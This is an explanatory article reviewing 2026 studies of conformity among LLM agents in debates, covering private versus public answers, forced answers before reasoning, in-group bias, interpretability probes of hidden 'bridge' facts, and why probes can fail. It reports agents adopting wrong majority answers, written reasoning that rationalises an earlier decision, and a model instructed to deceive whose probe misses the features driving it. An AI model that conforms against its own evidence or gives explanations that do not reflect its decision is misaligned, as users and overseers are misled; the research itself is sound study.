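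A better test is to change something the agent is supposed to rely on. Wang and colleagues made a large change to one rating in an opponent's profile, from 0.5 to either 0.92 or 0.08, and kept the rest of the situation the same. The agent's action changed in about 26% of cases, mostly in the expected direction. Agents therefore do use the ratings, and some actions may have stayed the same because a weak hand called for folding against any opponent. But the ratings are text in the prompt, so the test shows that a written note affects the move, not that the note captures how the model would otherwise represent the opponent.

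### Asking in private

People often go along with a group in public while privately keeping their own view, so researchers also question agents where the group can't see the answer. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question, such as which city a painter was born in, for 16 rounds. Some agents were attackers that kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the remaining agents the question in a separate call.

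With three attackers, the other agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%. Most studies of conformity report the reverse, public agreement without private change.

The two figures may differ largely because the private call requires an answer, while the discussion lets an agent ask a question or change the subject. In 58% of the turns with a false private answer, the agent's public message hedged on the claim or ignored it, which does not establish that the agent was hiding its beliefs. The private answer also comes from the same model and the same discussion text, so it is a second behavioural measure and does not show what happens inside the model.

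### Interrupting agents before they reason

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) examined agents closer to the moment of decision by stopping them before they could explain themselves. The study used three open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and 2,400 questions about facts, moral choices and requests that a model may need to refuse. Three copies of one model first answered a question independently. In each of three further rounds, every copy saw its own last response and those of the other two, then reasoned and answered again.

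Models sometimes change their answers just because they consider a question twice. To separate this from peer influence, the researchers added a reflection condition, in which the same agents answered the same questions for the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier responses.

They then took every response in which an agent had changed its answer, removed the written reasoning, and read off which option the model would choose immediately. If this forced answer matches the one the agent originally gave after reasoning, the change was already in place before the agent wrote any reasoning. The method needs a fixed set of options, so it excludes questions with numerical answers. The table shows how often the two answers matched, including in two variations on Qwen where other text replaced the removed reasoning.

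| Text before the forced answer | After debate | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen: none** | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| **Qwen: neutral filler** | 62.9% | 15.6% |
| **Qwen: reasoning about another question** | 52.6% | 48.0% |
| **Llama: none** | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| **Gemma: none** | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In all three models, more changes were already present at the start after debate than after reflection, though the difference was much smaller in Llama. Batra and colleagues conclude that in many debate turns the written reasoning elaborates on a decision the model has already made. If so, an agent's explanation of why its peers convinced it is unreliable.

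The filler was a neutral sentence about working carefully, repeated to the length of the missing reasoning. It left the gap between debate and reflection intact, so the amount of text before the answer doesn't explain the result. Substituting reasoning about another question reduced the gap from 43 points to 4.6. The researchers take this as evidence that text that merely looks like reasoning doesn't preserve the effect.

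This last result probably has a more mundane explanation: the unrelated text may have made the agents' choices more random. The gap closed mainly because the reflection figure rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, and reasoning about an unrelated question can hardly have led agents to their later answers. But most of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions have only two options, and the sample contains only agents that ended up switching. On a two-option question, such an agent would match its later answer half the time by picking at random.

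The same argument weakens the results for Llama and Gemma after debate, which are also close to one half. Those agents may have become unsure of their old answer after reading their peers' messages, but before they settled on the new one. Qwen's 65.4% is harder to explain this way. On the general-knowledge questions, which have more than two options, all of Qwen's changes were in place from the start, although the benchmark has only 60 such questions.

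### What in a peer's message changes the answer

To measure influence more finely, Batra and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers. If X is the agent's previous answer and Y is the answer of a peer that disagrees, the margin is

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

The researchers showed Qwen a peer's full message, only its final answer, or only its reasoning, and compared each to a prompt with no peer message. The full message raised the margin by 1.95, the reasoning by 1.31 and the answer by 0.59. Adding 1 to the margin multiplies the odds of Y over X by about 2.7, so the reasoning alone multiplied the odds by 3.7 and the answer alone by 1.8.

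On this measure, reasoning accounts for 69% of the combined influence in Qwen and 60% in Gemma. Those shares may be too high, because the researchers created the reasoning-only message by removing only the line that states the final answer. An argument for Y usually makes clear that Y is the conclusion, so that message probably still contains much of the answer. The separate effects of the reasoning and the stated answer added up to the full effect in Qwen, less than the full effect in Llama, and more than the full effect in Gemma.

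The researchers also changed who had supposedly written a message. In one experiment, they swapped the labels on the agent's own previous response and a peer's response, leaving both texts unchanged. In another, they described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The table shows how far each change moved the margin towards the answer in the message.

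| Change | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label the text as the agent's own** | 0.75 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| **Move the text without relabelling it** | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| **Professor instead of member of the public** | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| **Strong record instead of poor** | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |

Agents gave a text much more weight when they took it for their own. They were also influenced more by a peer's record than by its status, which is sensible, since a record on similar questions is direct evidence of reliability. All three models trusted a professor with a poor record less than a peer with no description. Status had a small effect in two of the models. Vijjini and colleagues found a slight advantage for high-ranking agents, but the roles in their study also gave one agent authority over the other, so the two findings are compatible.

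### Conforming to one's own group

Group labels can influence agents even when they give no information about reliability. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on nine kinds of task with one correct answer. The models answered after seven peers had all given the same wrong answer. Some prompts divided the participants into groups: Blue and Green, AI assistants and humans, or models of different families. The wrong majority belonged either to the agent's own group or to the other one.

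When participants had no group labels, agents abandoned their own answer for the majority's in 13.3% of trials. The rate rose to 16.7% when the majority came from the agent's own group and fell to 7.6% when it came from the other group. The arbitrary labels Blue and Green had the largest effect, as agents adopted the answer of a majority from the other colour in only 4.2% of trials. The exception was human majorities, which agents followed in 11.8% of trials, not significantly less often than unlabelled ones. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may learn deference to humans in training, or may assume that unlabelled participants are human.

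The rise for the agent's own group is small, and for model families it was not statistically significant. The trials without groups also differ in more than group membership, because their prompts lack the sentence about groups and the labels on the peers. Comparing 16.7% with 7.6% avoids this problem, since the prompts for both figures include the sentence and the labels.

In another experiment, an eighth participant gave the correct answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The effect on models depended on the groups.

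| Wrong majority from | No ally | Ally from the agent's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent's group** | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| **The other group** | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

When the majority came from the agent's own group, a correct answer from the other group made agents more likely to follow the majority's wrong answer. A model could produce the basic preference for its own group by imitating descriptions of experiments with people, which have found similar results. But simple imitation would also predict that an ally helps, and here an ally often had no effect or made errors more likely. The same pattern remained when the researchers marked peers as "safety-aligned" or not, so the labels are not just a stand-in for credibility.

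### When written reasoning helps

In the condition without groups, asking the agents to reason before they answered halved conformity, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Most of the group effects also shrank and lost statistical significance. This seems to contradict Batra and colleagues, who found that written reasoning often comes after the decision.

Both can be true, because Batra and colleagues looked mainly at agents that switched. Suppose 100 agents read a wrong majority answer, and 20 of them would follow it if they had to answer at once. After reasoning, ten of those return to their original answer and the other ten switch. The ten that switch give the same answer they would have given without reasoning, so someone studying only those agents would conclude that reasoning made no difference, even though it halved the number that conformed, from 20 to ten.

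An agent that first leaned towards a peer's answer, then reasoned its way back to its own, would be counted among those that kept their answers. Batra and colleagues interrupted a sample of these agents too and found that 97–99% already favoured the answer they kept. But that sample includes cases where no peer disagreed, so the share that reasoned their way back could be larger among agents with a disagreeing peer. Interrupting all of those agents and forcing an answer would show how often writing out their reasoning reverses a first reaction.

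### How influence reaches the answer

Batra and colleagues also traced how a peer's message affects the answer. They blocked all later positions in the text from attending to the disagreeing peers' messages, then measured how much of the messages' influence disappeared. A result of 100% means blocking attention had the same effect as replacing the messages with filler.

The attention block removed 132% of the peer's influence in Llama and 117% in Gemma. This is mainly a check on the method, because attention is how information moves between positions in these models. Values above 100% mean that the block pushed the answer further from the peer's than filler did, perhaps because blocking attention puts the model in an unusual state. In Qwen, the block removed only 80%, because three quarters of the layers use a running summary instead of ordinary attention to carry information between positions,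 and the block doesn't affect that summary. Examining only attention would therefore miss about a fifth of the influence in Qwen.

Blocking attention to the peers' messages only from the position where the answer begins removed about 20–30% of their influence. Most of the influence seems to reach the answer indirectly, through the text in between. The researchers also replaced a peer's words with the peer's activations, copied into an agent running on a different model. This moved the answer at most 11% as far as the words did.

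### What unanimous agreement is worth

Debate slightly improved accuracy over a majority vote on the agents' first answers, from 88.0% to 89.2% in Qwen and by a similar amount in Gemma. In Llama, the half-point improvement could easily be chance. But all three agents also agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection. The rate was 3.1 percentage points higher in Qwen, 3.6 in Gemma and 7.4 in Llama, where it was 19.2% of questions after debate and 11.8% after reflection.

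Debate makes agents agree more, so unanimous errors can increase even when the group is no less accurate. Unanimity is then no longer a sign of reliability. After debate, Qwen's majority was wrong on 10.8% of questions, and on 9.8% all three agents gave the same wrong answer. In roughly nine out of ten failures, then, a user would have seen no dissent to suggest an error.

Batra and colleagues express this loss of independence as an effective number of voters:

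n = 3/(1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. The number of effective voters falls from three when the agents' errors are independent (ρ = 0) to one when they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the agents' first answers differed, 12 rounds of debate left between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after 12 rounds of reflection.

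The agents usually settled on the answer that had the most support at the start. When a group began split two to one and later became unanimous, it adopted the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. This simple interaction mechanism explains much of the group's behaviour, whatever happens inside each model.

### A premise that nobody states

An agent that joins the majority may still hold information that conflicts with what it now says. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for such information using statements that take two steps to complete, such as one about the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. To answer "Madrid", the model has to work out that the country is Spain, which the statement never names. They call this unstated link the bridge.

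The agent first completes the statement alone, and only agents that get it right continue. Three scripted peers then give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and a moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again. The researchers check whether the activations at the position where the second answer begins still contain the bridge.

The researchers had first tried to read the agent's original answer from its activations, but the method failed a basic check. In this check, a coordinator ordered agents to report a particular letter whatever they thought, so the researchers knew that the stated answer differed from the agent's own. The readout ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases. Without this check, the researchers might have concluded that agents who give in always change their minds.

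The bridge was easier to find with a refinement of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. If h is the activation vector at some layer and W is the matrix that turns the final vector into word scores, the two methods compute

logit lens: W · norm(h)

Jacobian lens: W · norm(Jh)

The normalisation is the one the model applies before its output. The matrix J measures how small changes at this layer affect the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. The Jacobian lens therefore accounts for the usual effect of the remaining layers, unlike the logit lens.

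Ni and Zou scored each agent by the share of the chosen layers in which the bridge ranked among the 100 most favoured tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated entity of the same kind. They chose the layers using one set of facts and registered them in advance, then tested the method on facts with different bridges. The table shows the scores of agents that gave in.

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
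|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gave in, earlier answer visible** | 8% | 39% | 25% | 90% |
| **Bridge score, Jacobian lens** | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| **Bridge score, logit lens** | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| **Gave in, earlier answer hidden** | 89% | 73% | 36% | 71% |
| **Bridge score with answer hidden, Jacobian lens** | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that stated the majority's answer still represented the bridge to their own answer. The agents might have recovered the bridge from their earlier answers, which were still in the prompt, so the researchers replaced each of those answers with a note that the agent had submitted one. The bridge then appeared in all four models, including Llama, so the models can work it out from the question alone.

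The Jacobian lens's advantage is less certain than it appears from the scores. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the researchers had picked layers where it did better on the first set of facts. Lowering the cut-off from 100 tokens to ten also reduces the score to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and to zero in the other models. When the researchers compared ranks without a cut-off, the logit lens also placed the bridge above the unrelated entity, and did slightly better than the Jacobian lens in Gemma.

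When agents could not see their earlier answers, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers on 89% of questions, up from 8%, and two other models also gave in more often. This fits the finding of Batra and colleagues that agents give extra weight to text labelled as their own. Llama gave in less often, so seeing an earlier answer doesn't always make an agent less likely to give in.

### Representing a premise and believing it

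"Silent dissent" is a strong name for this result. The question is still in the prompt when the agent gives in, and reading it attentively is enough to work out the country. An agent could do that and then copy its peers' answer without registering the conflict. Ni and Zou acknowledge that the agent represents the premise but may not believe it.

Agents that gave in also showed a weaker trace of the bridge. Compared with the same questions when peers agreed with them, their score was 89% as high in Qwen3.5-4B, 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama. Either the peers partly displaced the agent's own reasoning, or the model did less of that reasoning once it could copy an answer.

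A missing trace is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator told agents what to say, the bridge almost disappeared in three of the models, even though they would have answered differently on their own. A model that has been told what to say may not need to work out the country, so Llama's score of 0.03 is not good evidence that its agents were sincerely persuaded.

Agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind their peers' answer, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the three models other than Llama. The model may only associate the answer with that bridge, without having worked out which mistake the peers must have made. For most types of question, many bridges fit the same wrong answer. If the answer is a country, for example, the bridge could be any of its cities. The answer does determine the bridge in the capital-city questions, but agents of three models never gave in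 on those.

To test whether the bridge could still affect the answer, Ni and Zou added its direction to the activations of agents that had given in. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, a much weaker result, especially as the researchers chose the strength afterwards. The injection had almost no effect in Gemma and none in Llama. The method works in all four models, since adding the direction of the original answer restored that answer in 66–98% of cases.

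Reading the bridge did not produce a better way to combine agents' opinions either. In free debates among three copies of a model, the researchers treated the candidate answer that ranked highest in each agent's activations as that agent's hidden vote. In the first round, the majority of hidden votes was no more accurate than the majority of stated answers in any of the models.

### Why readable information may go unused

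Suppose a model's activations contain one number, s, for a speaker's status and another, r, for its record. The model's leaning towards the speaker's answer is

m = 0 × s + 2 × r

A probe can read the status perfectly, but changing the status has no effect on the answer. If most professors in the data have good records, status will also predict whom the agent follows. Only an intervention that changes either the status or the record and holds the other fixed can show that the agent relies on the record.

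A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to the concept it is meant to detect. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard precaution: giving words random labels and checking whether the probe learns those too. If it does, it may be memorising words. Batra and colleagues found a related problem in their debates. They tested whether directions fitted to shuffled labels for emotions and moral concepts could separate moral questions from factual ones. At Qwen's best layer, one in ten of these directions reached an AUROC of at least 0.932 (the probability that a measure ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so guessing gives 0.5). Activations differ so much between topics that almost any direction can pick up some of the difference.

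In Qwen, the professor label was readable from the activations but had little influence. A direction for status separated professors from members of the public with an AUROC of 0.85, but the label moved the margin by only 0.08. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a sharper contrast in Gemma. The model's activations contained a readable signal for whether a gain or loss had been realised, and the signal carried over to new prompts, but steering along its direction did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. The paper treats sensitivity to prompts, readability and causal control as three separate standards of evidence.

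Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a model uses the same features that a probe relies on. Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive while judging factual statements as true or false, and the probe read truthfulness from its activations. The researchers split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly small changes in each affected the model's answer. The two lists of top features overlapped by only about 12%.

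Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The 27% is high partly because the researchers chose those features for their influence on the answer. The 6% is more useful, since a researcher who trusted the probe would have picked exactly those features. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False" regardless of which was correct, so removing the shared features did not make the model honest.

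### Which interventions settle the matter

Deleting information tests whether the model relies on it, while steering tests only whether the model can respond to it. The experiments on forgiveness showed that steering can change what a model says without changing what it chooses. After a deletion, researchers should also train a new probe to check that no other copy of the information remains.

Activation swaps are also more informative in some places than in others. To compare the causal influence of status and record, Batra and colleagues swapped the last layer's activations between runs at the position where the answer begins. Those activations determine the next word, so the swap largely copies the other run's answer and adds little to the behavioural result. They learned more from swapping activations at the words describing the peer's record. At layer 12 of 32, this transferred 24% of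 the record's effect in Qwen and 3% in Llama, which suggests that later positions had already picked up most of the information.

The training examples for a probe need the same care. Mohsin and Rahman found in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) that a probe trained on agents told to play a part may detect the instruction rather than the decision.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou added the bridge to agents that had given in, and showed that two of the models can still use it. Removing the bridge from agents that kept their answer, which they did not do, would test whether those agents need it to resist their peers. If removing it made them give in more often than removing an unrelated entity did, the bridge would be part of the reason they had held out.
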